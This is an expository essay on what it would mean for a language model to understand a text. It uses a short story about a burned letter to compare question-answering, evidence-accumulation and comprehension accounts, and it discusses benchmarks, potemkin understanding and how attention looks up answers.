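# What it would mean for an AI system to understand a text

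## Understanding a text: three accounts and one example

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text, usually with further training that makes it useful as an assistant. People give these models contracts, medical notes and novels, and get back summaries and answers that they would accept from a person as signs of understanding. People disagree about whether the models understand these texts, partly because they disagree about what "understand" means. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, observe that researchers in different disciplines use "understanding" and "reasoning" in different senses, and that their unstated assumptions about meaning and representation determine which evidence they treat as relevant. Two well-informed researchers can therefore examine the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

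Someone who claims that a model has understood a text might mean that it has settled the questions the text raises, that it has gathered enough evidence from the words, or that it has comprehended what the text is about. A very short story is enough to separate these claims:

> Mara left a letter in the drawer. While she was out, Tom put it in the stove and lit it. She came home and opened the drawer.

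Where did Mara leave the letter? What has become of it? Why did she open the drawer?

The opening sentence contains, almost word for word, the answer to where Mara left the letter. The words "burn", "fire" and "ash" do not occur in the text, so readers have to infer that the letter burned from what they know about paper and stoves. To explain why Mara opened the drawer, a reader also has to consider what she believed. She was out when Tom acted, so she presumably expected the letter to be where she left it. This explanation is only probable, since she may have opened the drawer to get the scissors.

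The story resembles the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983 to find out at what age children understand that other people can be wrong. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes it, a child watches someone put an object in one place, sees it moved while that person is away, and then says where the person will look for it. In Mara's case, the object no longer exists, and the question is why she acted, whereas the children had to predict an action.

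### Three levels at which readers represent a text

Until the early 1980s, many cognitive psychologists thought of comprehension as building and retrieving a mental representation of the text itself. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, date the change to two 1983 books, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and one by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch. Both books turned attention to the reader's representation of the events described. Van Dijk and Kintsch kept the older idea and built on it, and psychologists who follow them distinguish three levels of representation.

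The surface code is the exact wording and syntax. According to Graesser and Zwaan, readers usually keep it only for the clause they are working on. The textbase consists of propositions, which are the separate ideas the sentences express, apart from their wording, and the few inferences that connect them, such as that "she" is Mara. The situation model represents what the text is about. Van Dijk and Kintsch, quoted by Gernsbacher, called it the "cognitive representation of the events, actions, persons" and, in general, the situation the text describes.

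| Level | What it holds of the Mara story | What a reader could answer from it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wording (surface code) | The words in their order, for instance "put it in the stove and lit it" | Where Mara left the letter, by repeating the phrase |
| Propositions (textbase) | Mara left the letter in the drawer; Mara was out; Tom put the letter in the stove; Tom lit something; Mara came home; Mara opened the drawer | The same question in other words, and who moved the letter |
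| Situation model | A burned letter, a drawer without it, and a woman who was away and expects to find it there | All three questions |

In the phrase "lit it", "it" could refer to the letter or the stove. Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, list the cues readers use to decide what a pronoun refers to. One cue, structural parallelism, is the preference for something that had the same grammatical role in the previous clause. It favours the letter, which was the object of "put". General knowledge favours the stove, since people normally light a stove after putting paper in it. The letter burns whichever reading the reader chooses, and even if the reader never decides. The two readings therefore have different propositions in their textbases but, for every practical purpose, the same situation model.

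Evidence that people form this third kind of representation comes from a 1972 experiment by Bransford, Barclay and Franks, which Zwaan and Radvansky retell. Some participants heard that three turtles rested *on* a floating log and a fish swam beneath them. Others heard that the turtles rested *beside* the log. In a later recognition test, the sentences ended in "beneath it" instead of "beneath them". People who had heard "on" often wrongly believed they had heard the new version before, while people who had heard "beside" rarely did. The wording and the propositions changed in the same way for both groups, but only in the "on" version did the new sentence fit the original scene, because a fish that swims under turtles on a log also swims under the log. The participants had evidently stored the scene and confused sentences that fitted it.

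Links between sentences are not enough to produce such a scene. Zwaan and Radvansky reprint a paragraph by Samet and Schank about a Danish fishmonger called Anders, his cousin in prison, his wife's lost bathing cap and her double-parked car. Every sentence connects to the one before, but no situation emerges. Kintsch and Rawson give an example of the opposite failing, from a lesson on the heart. A reader may form a correct textbase of two sentences about valves without connecting it to any knowledge of the heart's chambers. That reader can recite the sentences and report that they are about valves, but cannot work out how the heart behaves. Similarly, a reader of the Mara story could report that Tom put the letter in a stove and still expect Mara to read it that evening.

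Kintsch and Rawson use the levels as convenient names for kinds of information and do not claim that the mind stores them separately. A situation model does not have to be a picture. Johnson-Laird's version covers time, space, cause, motive, persons and objects. Understanding the Mara story requires all of these, since its last sentence makes sense only to a reader who has placed Tom's act between Mara's departure and her return.

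### How a language model processes the story

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a numeric code. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", with the codes 359, 71 and 66291. The model then replaces each code with a vector, a long list of numbers that it learned in training. At this stage the vector for "letter" is the same whether the word means a piece of mail or a character of the alphabet.

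The vectors next pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream, an idea that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) states the update for a single position in one line, here with simpler symbols:

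hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l, and aₗ and fₗ are the contributions of the layer's attention and feed-forward parts. Attention draws information from other token positions, with more from those that matter more in the context. The feed-forward part works on each position by itself. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives the dimensions of one such model, Gaperon, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers at each position. A token's starting vector in Gaperon therefore receives 64 additions, two per layer. These additions can give the vector for "letter" information from "left", the nearest word that suggests something a person might leave for someone.

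In models of this type, attention lets each position use information from earlier positions but not from later ones. In the Mara story, the vector at "letter" in the opening sentence therefore contains nothing about the stove, which comes later, however many layers the vector passes through. If the model represents the burning at all, it must do so at "lit" or a later position. Only the last position has access to the whole text. A question typed after the story doesn't affect the story's vectors either, so the model has to find or work out the answer at the positions of the question and the reply.

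At the end, the model turns the final vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If the text continues with "The letter was no longer in the", a model that has kept track of events should give "drawer" a high probability and "stove" a lower one. The surrounding software picks a token by some rule, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the probabilities with any one text drawn from them. The same model can give a good answer on one run and a poor one on the next.

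None of this changes the model's parameters, the numbers fixed during training. Only the activations, the numbers computed for each text, differ between the Mara story and a recipe. So any understanding the model has of Mara must lie in the activations and in how the parameters transform them.

Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude from such a description that the model only predicts tokens and so cannot understand. The inference fails because the model was later trained for purposes other than prediction, and because the goal that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. The steps above are compatible with either a crude shortcut or an elaborate representation of Mara's household, and researchers have to study the trained model to find out which it uses.

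### Query resolution, accumulated weight and genuine comprehension

The names used here for the three senses of "understood" are descriptive labels. No established school goes by any of them, and one author may well combine two of the senses.

On the *query resolution* account, a system understands a text when it correctly answers the questions that people ask it or that the text itself raises. The Mara story implicitly raises some, such as what "it" refers to and why anyone would open a drawer after coming home. The account is attractive because teachers and examiners judge understanding this way. But it leaves open which questions count, because a text has no complete list of them. It also fits ordinary reading less well than examinations. Kintsch and Rawson liken normal comprehension to perception and contrast it with deliberate problem solving. A reader who learns that a turtle sat on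 a log and a fish swam under the log sees that the turtle is above the fish without having to ask.

On the *accumulated weight* account, understanding is the sum of many small pieces of evidence, some from training and some from the text. No single word establishes that the letter is gone. "Stove" makes fire possible, "lit" makes it nearly certain, "letter" implies paper, and a great many earlier texts connect paper with burning. Kintsch and Rawson's theory is partly similar, since it describes comprehension as the satisfaction of many constraints at once. The residual stream is also literally a sum. But the fact that each layer adds a vector does not show that each vector is a piece of evidence, or that a large enough total amounts to understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) expressly distinguishes understanding from "the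 mere accumulation of facts".

On the *genuine comprehension* account, understanding a text requires a usable model of what the text describes and, on some views, contact with the world or experience as well. Right answers or summed evidence are not enough. Beckmann and Queloz's view is close to the less demanding versions of this account. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts connect, and they describe three varieties that a language model could have. A model has conceptual understanding when one internal representation serves for many descriptions of the same thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects such representations into facts and keeps the facts up to date, as when the letter moves from drawer to stove. It has principled understanding when a compact rule has replaced a store of memorised cases. They argue that research on the insides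 of models has found examples of each, alongside much cruder mechanisms that work in parallel.

Adding one clause to the story shows how the accounts differ. Suppose the new clause says that Mara watched Tom through the window. The letter still burns, but the old explanation of why she opened the drawer no longer holds. A system that has stored the original story with its answers will get the new case wrong, even though it answered every question about the original correctly. The accumulated-weight account has a different problem. A few words must overturn a conclusion that the rest of the text supports, so the contributions cannot simply count in proportion to their number. A system with a model of the situation needs to change only what Mara knows, and the revised explanation follows.

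### Definition by test and definition by role

Query resolution can be given an *operational definition*, which defines understanding by a test. A researcher might write a hundred stories like Mara's, ask three questions about each, and stipulate that any system with at least 285 correct answers out of 300 understands such stories. The procedure is public, and others can repeat it. The drawback is that the test cannot be wrong about which systems understand. Even a system that passes by exploiting some regularity in how the researcher phrased the stories counts as understanding them, because the definition equates understanding with passing.

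On a *functional account*, by contrast, a state counts as understanding because of the role it plays in inference and action, whatever it consists of. To count as understanding that the letter has burned, a state should arise from the information about Tom and the stove, lead to the answer that the letter is gone, block the conclusion that Mara will read it tonight, and not arise if Tom puts the letter in his pocket instead. Tests are still useful on this account, though they can mislead. People often confuse a functional account with a definition by test because neither requires a brain or a conscious mind. Lin, for example, recommends describing models "in functional terms" but chiefly means describing which tasks a system performs reliably, which is closer to a definition by test.

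Researchers can examine roles directly by changing a model's internal state and observing the effect. Beckmann and Queloz report a criterion from recent philosophical work, under which an internal feature represents a thing only if it helps cause the system's behaviour towards that thing and the system's use of it explains why the system succeeds. Their main illustration is a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many descriptions, in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. The feature therefore affects the model's output and does not merely correlate with the bridge. However, a setting so far outside the normal range does not establish how the model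 uses the feature when it answers an ordinary question about San Francisco, which is what matters for a functional account.

### "Does S understand T?"

Chen, Grimm and colleagues, who work in philosophy, psychology and computer science, propose in *Machine understanding* (2026) that every claim about machine understanding should take the form "system S understands target T", with both S and T specified. S could be a whole class of systems, such as language models in general, one trained model, a trained model with tools or a human prompter to help it, or the model and its helpers as a unit. In the Mara story, what fire does to paper, where the letter went and what Mara believes are separate targets, and a system might understand one without the others.

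Chen and colleagues then consider two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of stored observations and scores 83% on a test. EQUATION uses the formula d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance, g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. EQUATION ignores air friction and scores 76%. One scientist says LOOK-UP understands more deeply because it scores higher. Another says EQUATION does, because its formula captures how distance depends on time. The scientists agree on all the facts about the two systems but disagree about what understanding is.

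The second scientist holds a *model-based* account, on which understanding consists in having the right representations, algorithms or other internal properties. The first holds an *ability-based* account, on which it consists in performance. Ability-based accounts can also favour EQUATION if the relevant ability includes new cases, because LOOK-UP cannot answer questions about times missing from the table. But observed performance is always finite, so someone using an ability-based account has to judge how general an ability it reveals, and systems tuned to a test can do well on it for reasons that do not carry over beyond it. Model-based accounts face a different problem, since a system may not use a representation it has. Chen and colleagues doubt that we would credit a person with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if the brain encoded the law but the person regularly misapplied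 it. They accept hybrid accounts that require both the right internal properties and the right performance.

An account from either family can add a requirement about history, which Chen and colleagues call etiology. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex. It has never encountered a second Alex, who is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in the same state. Anyone inclined to say that the system understands only the first Alex is relying on history, since nothing inside the system differs. An account can also require experience, as a mother does when she tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not yet know what love is. Chen and colleagues treat both requirements as optional and do not argue for any single account.

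Their most useful distinction is between what *constitutes* understanding and what is only *evidence* of it. The same finding can be either, depending on the account. Suppose a trained model, with no tools, answers all three questions about Mara correctly. If understanding the story is the ability to answer such questions, the answers are a small sample of that ability, and the case in which Mara looks through the window would enlarge the sample. If understanding means having a situation model, the answers are only indirect evidence, because the trained model could also have produced them from memorised stories. Now suppose researchers find activations that distinguish a burned letter from one in a pocket, and show that the trained model's replies depend on them. On a model-based account, these activations could be part of what the understanding consists in, while on an ability-based account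 they are at most a reason to expect good answers to questions nobody has asked yet. A critic who accepts both findings but objects that the trained model has never been near a stove is adding a requirement about its history, which more correct answers to the three questions would not meet.

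## Understanding as answering questions correctly

Researchers have long tested machines as teachers test pupils, by asking questions about a text. On the query-resolution account, a machine that answers correctly understands the text. One strength of this account is that it judges machines much as we judge people. Teachers cannot inspect a pupil's understanding directly, and people credit each other with understanding because of what they say and do. Anyone who denies that a machine understands when its answers are as good as a person's should be able to explain what it lacks and how we could detect that.

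### From Turing's test to reading benchmarks

Alan Turing described the best-known test of this sort in 1950, to replace the question of whether machines can think. An observer exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing likened the exchange to an oral examination, in which an examiner asks questions to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it by rote. Chen and colleagues describe the test as a criterion of intelligence and note that extending it to understanding would give an ability-based account. They also trace such accounts to Wittgenstein, who held that the meaning of a word is its use. On his view, a person understands "bottle" if they can use the word properly in different contexts.

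The test's main advantage is that the observer can ask anything. An observer who suspects that a machine has memorised the answers about Mara's letter can ask what she would have done if the drawer had been locked. However, the result depends on the observer's skill, and a machine could follow a story perfectly and still fail because it doesn't write like a human.

Early research on story understanding focused less on conversation and more on the content of stories. In 1977 Roger Schank and Robert Abelson identified causal chains, plans and goals as crucial to understanding stories of several sentences, according to Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (2020). Wendy Lehnert, who worked with Schank at Yale, wrote a program that answered questions about such stories. She thought answering questions was the strongest way for a program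 to demonstrate understanding, because questions can be about any aspect of a text.

Later researchers replaced the examiner with benchmarks, which are large fixed collections of passages and questions. One of the most widely used was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) of 2016. According to Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), it contains 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of words in the paragraph. Researchers score the systems by F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the right one. In 2017 the best system scored 84.7% and people scored 91.2%. By 2020, according to Dunietz and colleagues, systems had begun to match or exceed people on such benchmarks while still making basic mistakes on new material.

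### Deciding beforehand what a reader must know

Dunietz and colleagues accept that questions can be a good way to test comprehension. They object that benchmark designers choose questions because they look hard, without first deciding what a reader of the passage ought to know. They compare this to training to be a sprinter by copying whatever exercises look difficult in the gym.

The people who wrote SQuAD's questions received little guidance beyond one good example and one bad one. With so little guidance, people tend to write simple questions that a system can answer by matching words. Later designers made the task harder by requiring several steps of reasoning or adding questions with no answer. Other benchmarks borrow from exams for people. RACE, for example, uses English-learning materials for Chinese schoolchildren. But these exams rarely test what everyone finds obvious. No examiner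 would ask whether Mara's letter was still in the drawer while it was in the stove, but a system that gets this wrong has lost track of the story.

Dunietz and colleagues propose starting from a passage's content, which they define as the information it expresses, implies or relies on. For stories they draw up a *template of understanding*, a set of general questions that the test designer fills in with the people, things and events of a particular text. The questions fall into four overlapping groups, which they take from research by Zwaan and others on what human readers attend to. They recommend fiction because a system cannot find the events of an invented story in other documents. The template gives entries like these for the Mara story:

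| Group | What the questions ask | Sample answers for the Mara story |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where are people and things at each point in the story? | The letter is in the drawer until Tom moves it, and then in the stove. Mara is away when he moves it. |
| Temporal | What happens, in what order, and how long does each state last? | Mara leaves the letter before Tom moves it. Tom lights the fire before she returns. She expects to find the letter until she looks in the drawer. |
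| Causal | How do events and states bring about other events and states? | The letter burns, rather than staying whole in the stove, because fire reaches it and paper burns. |
| Motivational | How do beliefs, desires and emotions lead to actions? | Mara opens the drawer, rather than looking in the stove, because she wants the letter and believes it is where she left it. |

The words "rather than" are part of the proposal because Dunietz and colleagues interpret a "why" question as asking why one thing happened instead of some alternative. A good answer traces a chain of causes back from the event. In their example, a dog called Rover runs indoors because it is raining, things outside in the rain get wet, and most dogs prefer to stay dry. The comparable chain for Mara starts with her leaving the letter in the drawer. Things usually stay in drawers until someone moves them, and she did not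 see Tom move the letter, so she still believes it is there.

The answer to a "why" question depends on the alternative it is contrasted with. Mara opened the drawer rather than the stove because of her belief about where the letter was. She opened the drawer rather than leaving it shut because she wanted something from it, though the story doesn't establish what. Each contrast also suggests a "what if" question. If Tom had left the letter alone, Mara would still have opened the drawer, because her reason didn't depend on anything he did, and she would have found the letter. A system that has learned only that letters in stoves go with empty drawers could easily be wrong about whether she would have opened the drawer.

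The template partly solves the problem that a text has no complete list of questions. A designer can cover the obvious ones by going through Mara, Tom, the letter, the drawer, the stove and each event. The list still has no natural end, because a designer can always think of another alternative for a "why" question. The template also leads to the question of why Tom burned the letter, which the story does not explain. The correct answer is that we don't know, and a system that says he was a jealous husband has read something into the story. Dunietz and colleagues describe their template as a minimum, since it leaves out a story's message and how it resembles other stories. They do not claim to have solved the problem of scoring free answers. In a pilot test, they found strong signs that the systems of 2020 could not meet this standard, but those systems are much older than the models of 2026.

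The proposal by Dunietz and colleagues is less purely operational than it looks. They describe the template as an account of what an internal model of a story should contain at a minimum, and they choose questions that probe for that model. If a system answered every question correctly without having such a model, they would have to decide whether the answers or the model mattered more.

### Systems that answer from a table

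That decision is harder to avoid with LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls, because LOOK-UP's table scored 83% and EQUATION's formula only 76%. The table contains observations, which can reflect the air friction that the formula leaves out.

Suppose the table has entries for one, two and three seconds. For two seconds, EQUATION multiplies 0.5 by 9.8 by 4 and gets 19.6 metres, while LOOK-UP returns its stored figure, which may be slightly more accurate. For one and a half seconds, EQUATION gives about 11 metres and LOOK-UP gives no answer. Suppose also that the test had 100 questions, all about times in the table, and an examiner adds 100 about times not in the table. If EQUATION keeps its success rate, it still scores 76%, while LOOK-UP falls to 41.5%. Neither system has changed, so anyone who defines understanding by a test has to specify the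 questions before deciding which system understands more.

Even if the new cases suggest that EQUATION understands, someone still has to decide how much it understands. Chen and colleagues point out that its record might show that it understands falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. More tests can narrow this down without settling it, which is one reason researchers look inside a system even when they care mainly about what it can do.

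The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with no missing entries, whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Each time the observer types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass Turing's test for as long as the stored conversations last, and it could answer any question about Mara, including whether she would have opened a locked drawer, because someone has already written the answer down.

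Nobody could build such a machine. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word messages. Even if only one in a billion billion of them made sense, the machine would need a reply to each of a trillion opening messages, and then replies to everything the observer might write next. The example is still useful because the operational account is a definition, and a definition should cover imaginary cases too. If understanding is nothing more than giving right answers, Block's machine understands Mara's story. Block thought such a machine would obviously have no intelligence of its own. Many people agree, and they react the same way to John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written instructions.

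A defender of the operational account has two main replies. They can accept that Block's machine understands and distrust our reactions to a machine too large to imagine in detail. Or they can require an ability with no fixed limit, which the machine lacks because its stored conversations end. The second reply is more plausible, but it makes understanding depend on what happens after the last stored line. Up to that point, the machine answers as well as anyone. Most people are bothered that it never works anything out, but an account based only on answers cannot count that as a defect.

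Language models can answer questions about stories that nobody had written before, so they are not machines of Block's kind. They might still partly resemble LOOK-UP, by relying on familiar patterns that happen to fit most test questions. Jia and Liang found that the reading systems of 2017 did this. They took paragraphs from SQuAD and added a final sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One paragraph reported that John Elway had played in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. After Jia and Liang added that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had worn number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a system changed its answer from Elway, which was correct, to Dean. The average score of sixteen systems fell from about 75% to 36%. When people read paragraphs with one such sentence, chosen at random, their score fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%. Jia and Liang called the systems too stable because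 they treated a sentence that answered the question the same as one that merely shared its words. These results are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but they show that a large public benchmark had failed to distinguish reading a paragraph from finding a matching phrase in it.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) make the most direct recent attack on the operational account in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that examinations work for people because people misunderstand a concept, such as the haiku, in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A short examination can therefore rule out the usual mistakes.

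They call a question with this power a keystone, and their definition is exact. An interpretation f of a concept assigns 1 to every text it treats as valid, such as a definition or an example, and 0 to every other. Let f₀ be the correct interpretation and Fₕ the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of items that satisfies this condition:

if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f₀(x) for every x in S, then f = f₀.

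This means that any person who gets every item in S right must have the concept right. The guarantee covers only interpretations in Fₕ, so a language model with an interpretation that no person would hold might agree with f₀ on every item in S and still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of that name, and they call each item the model gets wrong a potemkin. They accept that a model that scores 95% on one random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another, but they deny that the score guarantees anything about other uses of the same concepts.

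They tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as the haiku), 9 ideas from game theory (such as the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). They used a correct definition as the keystone. The researchers graded all 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% of them correct. Whenever a model defined a concept correctly, they checked whether it could also classify examples as genuine or not, generate an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

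In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, correctly answered that it did not. The potemkin rate is the share of such tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. A model that guesses will classify half the examples incorrectly, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate so that 1 represents chance. The table gives the rates before and after doubling.

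| Model | Classification, as published | Classification, plain error rate | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
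| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The researchers also tested whether the models had consistent but mistaken concepts or conflicting ones. They asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of the concepts, and then asked each model, in a separate query, whether what it had produced was an example. The inconsistency score was twice the rate at which a model contradicted itself. It averaged 0.22, equivalent to a contradiction about 11% of the time, and ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

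Mancoridis and colleagues also used a procedure that needed no human graders. When a model answered a question from a standard benchmark correctly, they had it write five related questions, answer them, and grade its answers. They also had it write slightly wrong answers and grade those. The grades differed from the expected grades about 31% of the time, which they double and report as 0.62. They call this a lower bound because the procedure doesn't detect when a model approves its own mistakes.

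The error can be in the answer or in the grading. In one of the study's examples, a model invented a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then did not accept its own answer. The study's two automatic measures also rank the models very differently. The reasoning model o3-mini almost never contradicted itself about its own examples, yet its rate on the second measure was 0.66. It is therefore doubtful that both measure a single property called incoherence.

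### Objections and later tests

Critics object that people also recite definitions they cannot apply, for example when students memorise them for an exam. If so, reciting a definition is a poor test of understanding even for people, and a model that can define a slant rhyme but not recognise one may be making a mistake that people also make. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to a human comparison group. They argue from examples that a person who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes. They also concede that we may not believe a student understands the quadratic formula until we have seen them use it a few times.

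To address this point, they repeated the analysis with keystones that required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed the longer test did only modestly better on ten further questions. This supports their claim that success on a few items predicts success on others less well than examiners would like. The stronger claim that no human would show the same pattern would need a comparison with humans.

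The scaling has also attracted criticism, since a reader who sees 0.55 will probably assume that the models got more than half the classifications wrong, when the true figure was 27.5%. The doubled number shows how far a model is from guessing, but the plain error rate is easier to interpret. Halving gives the correct rate only for classification and the two automatic measures, and would understate the errors in generation and editing.

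Some of the labels are less certain than the precision of the scores implies. According to the appendices of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, the examples of psychological biases came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum, and the correct label was the majority view of three psychologists. Whether a post shows naive cynicism is a matter of judgement, so a model that disagrees with two of the three psychologists may understand the concept but read the post differently. This explanation is less plausible for game theory, because programs checked the generated and edited games.

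The study dates from June 2025, and newer models had replaced all seven by October 2026. No one appears to have repeated it on models released in 2026, so its rates may not hold for current systems. *Comprehension Without Competence* (July 2025) reports a related result from a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. When asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, the model answered that 9.11 is larger because 90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place. That reason is correct but supports the opposite answer. The paper uses "comprehension" for the ability to explain a procedure and "competence" for the ability to carry it out, so by its definition the model comprehended decimals, though a teacher would probably say it did not.

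*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a July 2026 test of whether models can recognize false definitions. The researchers altered definitions of technical terms to make them wrong and asked models whether to accept them. Every model accepted 69 of the false definitions. One false definition described a standby component that takes over when a failure occurs, but omitted that the failure must be in the primary component. The researchers suggest that reasoning models fill in such omissions from background knowledge and so fail to notice them. Readers must fill in omissions to conclude that Mara's letter burned in the story, but the same habit makes it harder to check a definition.

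Wrong answers can also mislead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction between *competence*, an underlying capacity, and *performance*, its expression on a particular occasion. A child may fail a false-belief test because she doesn't understand the question's wording. Similarly, a model without assistant training may be unable to reply in the required format, yet assign the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

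*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measures a gap of this sort for grammar. It compares a model's accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones by their probabilities with its accuracy when asked about grammar. For Google's Gemma 3 models before assistant training, in the languages with the most training data, the difference was 0.473 for the smallest model and 0.070 for the largest. The smallest model had far more grammatical knowledge than its answers showed, which is the reverse of the potemkin pattern because the model used grammar well but explained it poorly.

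How accurately a model answers can also depend on the language of the text, even when the content is comparable. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) reports on five models that answered questions less accurately in other languages than in English. The pooled difference was 0.078, and about 0.016 remained after the researchers allowed for the difference they found between English and Portuguese. If a model answered correctly about Mara in English but wrongly in Fon, a West African language, an examiner would have to decide whether it had understood the story. Someone who accepts the operational account could say that it understands the English text but not the Fon text. Someone who thinks of understanding as having a situation model would want to know whether the AI failed to build one from the Fon text or built one but failed to express it.

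### What a right answer establishes

If performance constitutes understanding, a right answer is a small part of the understanding itself, and nothing further needs to lie behind it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) cites the philosopher Robert Brandom as a defender of this position. Brandom thinks a student of mathematics should practise the moves until he has mastered them rather than wait for an inner light. On this view, the potemkin results contain no illusion. A model that defines haikus well but classifies them badly has one ability and lacks another, and we can describe its understanding of haikus by listing both. Whether that understanding is enough depends on what the user needs, since the model could be relied on to define haikus for a glossary but not to judge a haiku competition.

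One right answer still establishes very little on this account. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers seldom equate understanding with answering the questions on their own benchmark. Researchers use the score to claim something broader, such as a capacity for reasoning, and extend their tests to new cases to support that claim. So even people who judge understanding by performance treat the results they have as evidence of how the system would perform on questions they haven't tested.

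If performance is only evidence of understanding, the strength of a right answer as evidence depends on how likely a system without understanding would be to give it. Suppose that systems with a situation model correctly say where Mara left the letter 98% of the time, and that systems that only match phrases do so 95% of the time. A right answer then multiplies the odds that a system has a situation model by only about 1.03 (0.98/0.95). If the question is instead what Mara would have expected to find if she had watched Tom through the window, and the figures are 90% and 30%, a right answer triples the odds. Starting from even odds, three such answers would raise the probability to about 96%, provided that the system's chances on each question were independent. That assumption is risky, because a system that has learned the pattern of one false-belief story may answer every story with that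 pattern correctly.

A keystone is a question that people without understanding almost never get right. Examiners have taught many pupils, so they know roughly how often pupils who don't understand a text still answer such a question correctly. They don't know how often a new language model without understanding would do so, and they cannot assume that the rate is the same.

Queloz and Beckmann explain why people nevertheless want evidence of understanding and not just a record of success. They use "competence" for a property of behaviour and "understanding" for a property of how a mind is organised. We rarely see enough of someone's behaviour to know how they will cope with unfamiliar conditions. A passenger, for example, cannot watch a pilot land in every kind of weather, but can use signs that the pilot understands flying as a shortcut for deciding whether to trust them. Signs of understanding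 also help people decide whom to learn from.

Inferring competence from correct answers works well for people because the two usually go together. Chen and colleagues give the example of the bar exam, which American law graduates take before they can practise. A high score is good evidence of a graduate's competence because it plausibly reflects legal knowledge and the experience and abilities that usually come with it. They report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored in the top tenth. Its score didn't reflect any experience of legal practice, and may not have reflected the ability to handle new cases, which the exam tests in people. A client who would hire a graduate because of that score would need another reason to trust GPT-4 with the same case.

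## How a model looks up an answer in a text

Researchers can now describe much of how some models answer the easiest kind of question about a text, such as where Mara left her letter. The process resembles a lookup, in which the model matches the question to a position in the text and copies information forward from there. A correct answer alone doesn't show this process, so anyone who thinks a system understands a text when it correctly answers questions about it can now examine how it does so and decide whether that still looks like understanding.

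### Attention as a lookup

Lookups depend on attention, which moves information between token positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the design behind today's language models, gives this formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The model calculates three vectors for each position by multiplying the position's residual-stream vector, the running sum of what earlier layers have added there, by three matrices learned in training. The *query* determines which positions this one will draw information from, the *key* determines which queries it will match, and the *value* is the information it passes on. Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the positions, stacked into tables. The names are an analogy with a database, which compares a user's query with the keys of its records and returns the value of the record that matches. A query in a language model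 is a list of numbers, and it need not correspond to any question in English.

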